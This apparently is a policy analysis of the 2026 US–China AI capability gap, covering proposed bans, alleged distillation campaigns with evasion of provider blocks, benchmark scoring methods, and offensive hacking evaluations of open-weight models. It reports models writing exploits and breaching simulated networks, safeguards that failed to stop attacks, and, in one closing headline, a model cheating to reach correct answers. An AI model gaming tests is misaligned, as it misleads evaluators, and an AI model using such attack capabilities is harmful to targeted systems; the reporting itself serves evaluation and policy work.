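The 12 recommendations include a public programme to build better American open-weight models, which Uren thinks is the best idea in the report. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* describes restrictions under which the government would ban Chinese-developed models from its own systems and from work on federal contracts, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop cybersecurity grants from paying for them. An order made public in October already bans DeepSeek, but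 no other Chinese developer, from federal civilian agencies' systems.

The proposed bans would depend on a group of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running". A contractor cannot comply with a ban on Chinese models unless its software suppliers tell it which base model each product uses. A useful inventory would have to record that base model as well as the product's name. It should also record what data the model can reach, since a model that summarises restaurant reviews is far less of a concern than one that reads a power company's email. China already requires apps to name the filed model they use, but the United States has no equivalent rule.

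Officials could use an inventory to identify whom to warn when CAISI finds a serious weakness, but it would not help them find attackers, because criminals would not report the models they use. The House report mentions an intruder who broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, reportedly using a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, 179 AI companies urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined them. OpenAI and Google sell competing models and might have gained from a ban, so their support is more telling than that of firms whose costs would have risen. A disclosure rule would leave companies free to use these models and give the government most of the information it lacks.

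### The dispute over distillation

The House report also claims that much of China's apparent progress comes from copying American models. It relies partly on an 8 September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, so the two documents are not independent evidence. The agencies say six Chinese developers extracted billions of tokens from American models in millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

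| Developer | When | What the agencies say it copied |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Reasoning, writing and legal work, for R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | GPT-4o data for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 data for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Programming and customer service, from Claude and GPT-5 |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Reasoning and programming, from Claude and Gemini |
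| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Programming and agent skills, from Claude and GPT-5 models |
| Z.ai | By mid-2026 | Reasoning, from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 |

To get around the American companies' blocks on Chinese users, the developers allegedly used "transfer stations", grey-market services that forward requests and hide their origin. They also shared pools of premium subscriptions among their engineers and switched automatically to another route when one was blocked. MiniMax tried to make Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, operate as if it were a MiniMax product.

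The agencies published detailed accusations but not the records behind them, and at least one detail cannot be right as written. They say DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they name include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September. R1 had been public since January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but then the dates are wrong. The models they accuse Moonshot AI of copying also include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. These errors don't disprove the main accusation, but they suggest that somebody merged several lists without checking them closely.

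Beijing rejected the accusation. DeepSeek had already given an account of V3's training data, which Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes. The company said it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added OpenAI output in the last phase of pretraining. This denial covers only pretraining and OpenAI, whereas the agencies' accusations mostly concern skills that developers teach in post-training, and the agencies also name Anthropic, Google and xAI.

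Both sides have interests in the dispute. The American companies hold the account records that would show distillation, and they want to stop cheaper rivals from taking their customers. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect distillation, while a bill in Congress would have the government identify offenders and consider sanctions. The Chinese companies could face those sanctions if they admitted to distillation.

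Large-scale distillation probably took place, given how many companies and agencies describe it. How much it contributed is far less certain. The agencies call it the core of Chinese AI development, but the number of tokens can't establish that. Ten billion tokens would be less than 0.1% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3, yet they could still have a large effect in post-training, which used under 0.2% of V3's chip-hours. Settling the question would require training the same model with and without the copied data and comparing the results.

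If the agencies are right, blocking distillation would slow Chinese developers and give governments more time to prepare. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the signs the agencies advise companies to watch for, such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. Companies could then switch a suspected copier to a weaker model, or alter its answers, without telling it. But a legitimate business running agents overnight would show some of the same signs. If a provider mistook a hospital for a copier, the hospital would get worse answers and have no way of knowing why.

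## DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2: measuring the gap in months

CAISI's 2025 evaluations showed that Chinese models solved fewer tasks than GPT-5, but not how many months behind they were. On 1 May 2026 CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, which DeepSeek had released a week earlier with downloadable weights, was about eight months behind the American frontier. In July it found that Z.ai's new GLM-5.2 was about as good as an American model six months older. Other estimates from 2026 range from six weeks to ten months, mostly because they measure different things.

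### How CAISI turns right and wrong answers into a score

The benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that a plain average of the scores would mean little. CAISI (2026) combined them with a method based on item response theory (IRT), which examiners use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. In CAISI's version, the AI models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

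p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher than the difficulty, and 27% if it is one unit lower. Software then searches for the abilities θ and difficulties δ that best fit all the results.

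Because the method estimates difficulty, the models don't all have to take the same tests. A model that solves half of a hard set gets a higher score than one that solves half of an easy set. V4 Pro attempted only some of the tasks in one hacking benchmark, so CAISI used the method to estimate its score for the whole benchmark.

CAISI fitted the statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. Otherwise, a benchmark with thousands of short questions would have outweighed one with a few dozen long tasks.

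The published scores use a scale on which 400 points mean tenfold odds. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The difference is 460 points, so on any given task GPT-5.5's odds are

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14

times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. GPT-5.5's odds are then 14 to 1, and it succeeds 14 times out of 15, or about 93% of the time.

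| V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The raw benchmark scores look much closer than this. On SWE-bench Verified, for instance, GPT-5.5 solved 81% of the tasks and V4 Pro 74%. One reason is that every benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose both models always solve one third of the tasks and always fail another third, and V4 Pro solves half of the rest. V4 Pro would then score 50% and GPT-5.5 about 64%, even though GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task in the remaining third are 14 times as high. The factor of 14 is also an average over domains, and the two models were almost level in mathematics.

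### From a score to a number of months

CAISI plots each model's score against its release date and draws one trend line for the United States and another for China. A model counts towards its country's line only if it scored higher than every earlier model from that country. In the July assessment, the lines start with OpenAI's o1 because leading models began to reason at length at that point, and a line that included older models would mix two rates of progress.

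The lag is the time between a Chinese model's date on the chart and the earlier date when the American line was at the same height. Comparing the Chinese model with the American one closest in performance provides a check. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before V4 Pro.

The scores can also be roughly converted into months. If the American frontier rose by 460 points in about eight months, it rose by nearly 60 points a month. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro is 28 points either way, or about half a month. Chance variation in the results therefore matters far less than the choice of tests, as DeepSeek's own figures show.

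### Why DeepSeek's own results looked better

According to DeepSeek's technical report, V4 Pro was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. These are CAISI's results, as percentages, with GLM-5.2's July results added for comparison.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 (estimate) | 39 |
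| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 | 75 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 | 42 |
| Science problems (FrontierScience) | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 | 75 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 | 91 |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 | – |
| Mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 | 99 |
| Mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 | 96 |
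| Mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 | 98 |

In mathematics and science, CAISI's figures support DeepSeek's claim. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the five tests in those subjects and came within a point of it on the fifth. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 are held-out benchmarks, so developers have had little or no chance to train on the questions. CAISI built PortBench and keeps it private. In each task, the model must rewrite a program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check the result. CAISI used a "semi-private" set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen.

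These results don't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public tests. CTF-Archive is public, and V4 Pro did badly there too. The three tests on which it did badly also leave more room for improvement than the mathematics tests. The American models scored at least 90% on every mathematics test, so those tests could hardly have shown a large gap. Another possibility is that DeepSeek reported the tests that suited its model. CAISI had committed to a set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that made V4 Pro look bad.

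Better evidence for a general pattern comes from *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks by the makers of one of them, WeirdML. For each benchmark, it records when a closed model first scored above 5%, 10%, 15% and so on, and how much later an open-weight model did. For example, DeepSeek's R1 passed several of these marks 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. Across about 110 such comparisons, open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

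Two other problems may explain part of this difference. Testers often run open models through hosting companies, which sometimes set them up badly, and the developers of closed models may have seen some of the "private" questions. Both would exaggerate the gap on private tests. CAISI avoided the hosting problem by running the Chinese models on its own servers.

NIST is extending the use of held-out tests, which rely on data that developers never see. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a program, announced on 27 July 2026, in which outside experts supply the test data. NIST runs leading models on the data and gives the experts the results.

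CAISI weighted each domain equally, which gave a lot of influence to the tests on which V4 Pro was weakest. With only the nine benchmarks in the table, the hacking challenges and ARC-AGI-2 would each make up a fifth of the score and PortBench a tenth, for a combined half, while each mathematics test would make up less than 7%. The older benchmarks in CAISI's fit change these shares somewhat. This weighting makes sense for a government worried about hacking and autonomous software work, but someone who wanted a model to solve science problems could fairly call V4 Pro nearly up to date.

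### What V4 Pro cost to run

CAISI looked for an American model about as good as V4 Pro and about as cheap per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini qualified, with a score of 749. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks CAISI could compare, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out the cost of failed attempts.

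The two companies' prices, in dollars per million tokens, help explain the range:

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

Cached input is text that the service has already processed. An agent uses a lot of it because it rereads its earlier work at every step. A job with 100,000 new input tokens, 2 million cached ones and 30,000 output tokens would cost $0.31 with V4 Pro and $0.36 with GPT-5.4 mini. Summarising a new 200,000-token document in 5,000 tokens would cost $0.37 with V4 Pro and $0.17 with GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro is therefore cheaper for long agent tasks, which are also the tasks a hacker would want to automate.

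### GLM-5.2 in July 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, with overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so GLM-5.2 was about six months behind overall. In hacking, it matched a model released only four months before it.

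Some of the two months that Chinese developers appeared to have gained since April could come from a change in the set of tests. The July assessment left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's weakest tests, and added a hacking benchmark that V4 Pro had not taken. On the eight tests in the table that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro both took, GLM-5.2 led by more than three points on only one, the hacking challenges. It did slightly worse than V4 Pro on PortBench.

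Like DeepSeek, Z.ai overstated its model's abilities. It placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, below the older Opus 4.6's 60%.

### Objections to CAISI's method

A test can underestimate a model if the testers don't know how to get the best out of it, a problem researchers call poor elicitation. CAISI ran every model with the same simple agent program and a fixed token budget. This is fair in one sense, but it penalises a model that works best with its developer's own tools or needs more tokens to finish. CAISI acknowledges that, for reasons like these, its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers'.

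This applies to American models too. According to a reader's comment under *How far behind are open models?*, the organisation that runs ARC-AGI-2 measured about 69% for Opus 4.6 and 85% for GPT-5.5, both roughly six points above CAISI's figures. CAISI averages the scores differently, which may explain some of the difference. CAISI's results would be biased against DeepSeek only if its settings lowered V4 Pro's scores more than the other models', and nobody has shown that they do.

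Small details can matter a lot, though. Z.ai supplied a short prompt for mathematics questions that asked the model for an explanation, an exact answer and its confidence. Without it, GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. Near the top of the range, that is a big difference in odds. A drop from 98% of problems solved to 90% lowers the odds of solving a problem from 49:1 to 9:1. CAISI used the prompt, but a tester who didn't know about it would have underrated GLM-5.2.

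For the July capability tests, CAISI also used versions of the American models with some of their safeguards switched off. The results therefore compare what the models can do, and an ordinary customer might find the American models less helpful with hacking than the tested versions were.

CAISI's statistics can also be challenged. It chose the simplest form of IRT, which assumes that all tasks separate strong models from weak ones equally well and that one number can describe each model. One number doesn't describe V4 Pro well, because the model is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at abstract reasoning. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of models, tests and methods. They found that the estimation methods able to handle large benchmarks can rank models unreliably when there are few models or the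 models have similar abilities. CAISI's analysis covered 35 models, which is few by the standards of school testing, and CAISI has not said which estimation method it used.

Changing the tests can also distort measured progress. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examines seven models that METR measured with both an old and a new version of its test of how long a task AI can complete. A doubling on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise on the new one, so joining the two records without adjustment would overstate the rate of progress. IRT reduces this problem if enough models have results on both sets of tests. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 models with results on both.

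Even so, a statistical model has advantages over a plain average. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, shows that this kind of model can reveal how hard each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. CAISI promised in May to publish a fuller account of its method. Outsiders would need that account and the scores of all 35 models to check the lag.

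Finally, CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to win. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI probably has a political agenda. The best defence of CAISI's estimate is that independent estimates are similar. The WeirdML team's figure for private benchmarks is, if anything, slightly larger. It is also unclear which result the administration would prefer, since a large lead would make its policies look successful and a small one would help it argue against regulation.

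### Why other estimates differ

Some organisations express the gap as a percentage. Stanford University's AI Index did so in April 2026, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), and the financial research firm Bloomberg Intelligence did so in October, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Epoch AI measures the gap in months, using its own index, which is also based on IRT. The blogger scaling01 also uses months in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), which tries two indexes on Kimi K3, the model Moonshot AI released in July.

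| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | Best Chinese and American models on public leaderboards, March 2026 | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's best model on LiveBench | 3% |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.5 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch AI's index | About 5 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
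| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months |
| CAISI | V4 Pro and American models | About 8 months |

A percentage gap between two scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise, and it also depends on where the scale starts. V4 Pro's score of 800 is 37% below GPT-5.5's 1260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 20%, but the odds the scores imply would stay the same.

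LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, has a natural zero, so its scores can be meaningfully compared in percentage terms. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, about 3% below the 83.4 of Anthropic's best model, but it made 14% more mistakes. Test scores tend to bunch together as they approach 100, so two models can be close on an easy test and far apart on a harder one.

Chinese state media favor the smaller estimates of the gap. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) repeats Stanford's conclusion that the gap had "effectively closed", and quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put it at two to three months. It also quotes Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, who said, much as CAISI found, that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use.

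scaling01's two results for Kimi K3 differ because the indexes reward different skills. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and Kimi K3 was good at both. Epoch AI's index estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Its data for Kimi K3 included very hard mathematics, on which the model was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2.

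The estimated lag also depends on the method used to measure it. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. When scaling01 compared trend lines instead, the lag was 6.1 months. Trend lines are less affected by the timing of individual releases, but they can miss a sudden change in the rate of progress.

Epoch AI's figures for open-weight models show a similar effect. Since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points, or four months. But Epoch AI also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, and at that rate 8 points would take seven months. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. If the leader's newest model is 8 points better than its model from four months ago, a follower that matches the older model is four months behind in time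 but seven months behind at the average rate of progress.

Sources disagree about whether the gap is growing. In May, The Decoder said that CAISI's chart showed it widening, while the Artificial Analysis index showed it holding fairly steady. CAISI's text says only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months, which suggests a steady lag. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, a set of personal notes on the chart by tomwong001, also describes two similar slopes, six to nine months apart.

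By late November 2026, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. In July, scaling01 had projected from the index that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. After July, American companies released much stronger models, and Artificial Analysis added tests on which Chinese models did worse, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, from Tom's Hardware, suggests that the lag could grow to nine months if American companies manage to stop distillation.

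All these lags are backward-looking, meaning they give the age of the American model that a Chinese one has just matched. A government that wants to know how long it has to prepare needs a forecast of the forward-looking gap, the time until a Chinese model matches the best American one of today. scaling01 made such a forecast for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. It estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview's general ability in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a plausible range of about 9 to 14 months. On the same index, the backward-looking lag was only five or six months. An official who used that lag as a deadline might prepare sooner than necessary, but that would be less harmful than preparing too late.

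### The gap in the debate on slowing AI development

American politicians and companies use these figures to argue about whether the United States can slow AI development without falling behind. David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Dario Amodei wants to slow development, but argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them.

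By that reasoning, the choice of measure could decide the policy. If American companies stopped for six months, they would still be ahead according to CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro. They would have lost the lead according to scaling01's estimates for Kimi K3, after only about six weeks in the estimate based on the Artificial Analysis index.

ChinaTalk disputes the idea that each month American companies delay a release shortens their lead by a month, because Chinese developers progress partly by following American ones. It cites IFP's estimate that distillation alone gains Chinese developers about 6.5 months, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without any American work to follow. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

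Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead, but perhaps by less than people expect. IFP's figures imply that each doubling of compute adds roughly three months, so American companies that gave up half their compute would lose only about three months. These estimates rest on little evidence, especially about distillation. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead for models that companies have built but not released, which public tests don't cover.

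80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, puts the lag at about six and a half months, within Sacks's range, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that Chinese developers could not keep up without American help, including chips, so the fear of being overtaken is a weaker reason not to slow down.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, thinks no number would end the argument. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard from several people that the United States should get further ahead so that it could slow down more comfortably. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer, and the policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better.

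Qian says that people who are shown a comfortable American lead in model ability turn to a different advantage that China has, such as electricity. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI computing. Others point to Chinese researchers returning home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian concludes that the fear of losing a race has more to do with psychology than with test results.

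Qian's account explains why talk of China catching up persisted through a year in which CAISI and Epoch AI kept finding a lag of several months, though conversations on one trip can't show that nobody in Washington has a threshold in mind. Measurements could settle the debate only if politicians agreed on the tests and said in advance how large a lead they would accept. The choice of test matters because Kimi K3 was either six weeks or five months behind, depending on the index.

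## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: hacking ability in downloadable models and the time to prepare

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and write working exploits without human help. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to take over a program or make it leak data. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, but gave selected defenders access through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a post by Anthropic researchers (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

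The defenders' head start would end when an open-weight model could do the same. In April nobody knew when that would happen. Chinese developers then released three candidates: GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August. On one measure, GLM-5.3 ended the head start after less than five months.

Some people doubted that the head start was worth much. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos, often more cheaply. But even if a model finds nothing that a good researcher would miss, it can search far more software than the available researchers could, which helps attackers as much as defenders.

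### UK AISI's test of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published on 17 July 2026, was the institute's first public estimate of the gap in hacking ability. The testers used 70 short tasks that older models had also attempted. Eighteen suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit those with one to three years in the field, 19 suit those with three to ten years, and eight suit those with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

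GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best hacking models of four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. CAISI independently found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The institute also tested the models on "The Last Ones", the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had completed in six of ten attempts. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not a leading hacking model even when new.

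UK AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the short tasks more because it has many more of them. The simulated attack is closer to what a bank fears, but when a model stalls there, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. A human hacker steering the model could help with the second problem.

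The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could try V4 Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts would help if the model failed by chance, but not if it always failed at the same step.

GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro had caught up only with American models from before April. UK AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made that month. If they did so four to seven months after Mythos Preview was announced, an open model of that ability would arrive between early August and early November.

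### Kimi K3: results before the weights

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers at UK AISI and CAISI assessed the model in the interval. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

Besides the simulated attack, they used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in the Chrome browser. A model earns points for each stage it reaches, from triggering the flaw to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target.

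| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

Kimi K3 clearly outperformed GLM-5.2 but was still clearly worse than the leading American models. Its one complete attack showed that a downloadable model could break into a small, weakly defended network on its own if someone first gave it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders or security tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

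The numbers are rough. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%, and zero successes in 41 tasks is consistent with a rate of up to about 7%. The testers also calculated an overall hacking score with CAISI's IRT-based method, but its margin of error was unusually wide because difficulties hosting Kimi K3 meant they could base the score only on ExploitBench.

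The American models ran without their outer safeguards, as in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

By around late August, at least one open model could write a complete exploit for a modern browser engine, though an official reading these results in late July could have concluded that none could.

### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview

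In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai had trained the model specifically to find vulnerabilities and gave selected security partners controlled access during the delay. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register for access to their strongest hacking models, with no end date.

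Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which take up about 320 gigabytes at one byte each. That is a fifth of the size of Kimi K3, so many more organisations have the hardware to run it.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. It found that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

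Anthropic's results followed on 29 September. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). This difference could easily be due to chance. On a second, private benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none.

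Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to distrust open ones. OpenAI has the same interest, and its president, Greg Brockman, had published a warning on 17 August about open models with strong hacking skills. But it is unflattering for Anthropic to report that a free model had matched the one it considered too dangerous to sell. Testers with no product to sell also found that GLM-5.3 was far better at writing exploits than earlier open models.

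### The Japanese test that first got it wrong

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, published its own ExploitBench results on 30 October. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion.

At first GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below GLM-5.2's 2.80. The testers read the records and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks the model had never submitted code for grading. They changed three settings, mainly so that the model could see its earlier reasoning as it worked, and repeated the test.

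| Model | First average | Average after the correction | Tasks at the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.61 | 8.34 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.22 | Not retested | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.80 | 3.37 | 0 |

GLM-5.3's score rose almost fourteenfold when the testers changed the settings, although the model was the same. They noticed the problem because the first score was absurdly low. If the original settings had only halved the score, they might have published it.

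After the correction, the Japanese figure is consistent with the scores from Z.ai (about 8.70 points) and CAISI (about 9.8). CAISI gave the model three tries at each task and counted the best, while the Japanese institute normally allowed one. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that its score also combines results from three revisions of each task. More chances should produce a higher score, so the three results probably measure much the same ability.

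On 2 October the Japanese institute reported that the ability to write advanced exploits had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It based this on GLM-5.2, although Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 more than a month earlier.

### Four months or seven?

| Tester | Open model | What it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
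| UK AISI, simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Leading American models | About 4 months |
| Anthropic, ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | Mythos Preview | 4 to 5 months, counting from the announcement |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Closed models on its hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The Anthropic row has a range because Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but people could not download it until nearly five months after. Preparation time depends on the later date, because Z.ai controlled who used the model until then.

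Epoch AI's estimate is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier, in early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. The estimates most likely differ because GLM-5.3 is better at writing exploits than at other kinds of hacking, and Epoch AI's index covers more kinds.

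Irregular, a security research company, found evidence for this when it tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, Irregular first saw this kind of progress in closed models with GPT-5.2, which was eight months older than GLM-5.3. UK AISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which lagged closed models by longer on the simulated attack than on short tasks.

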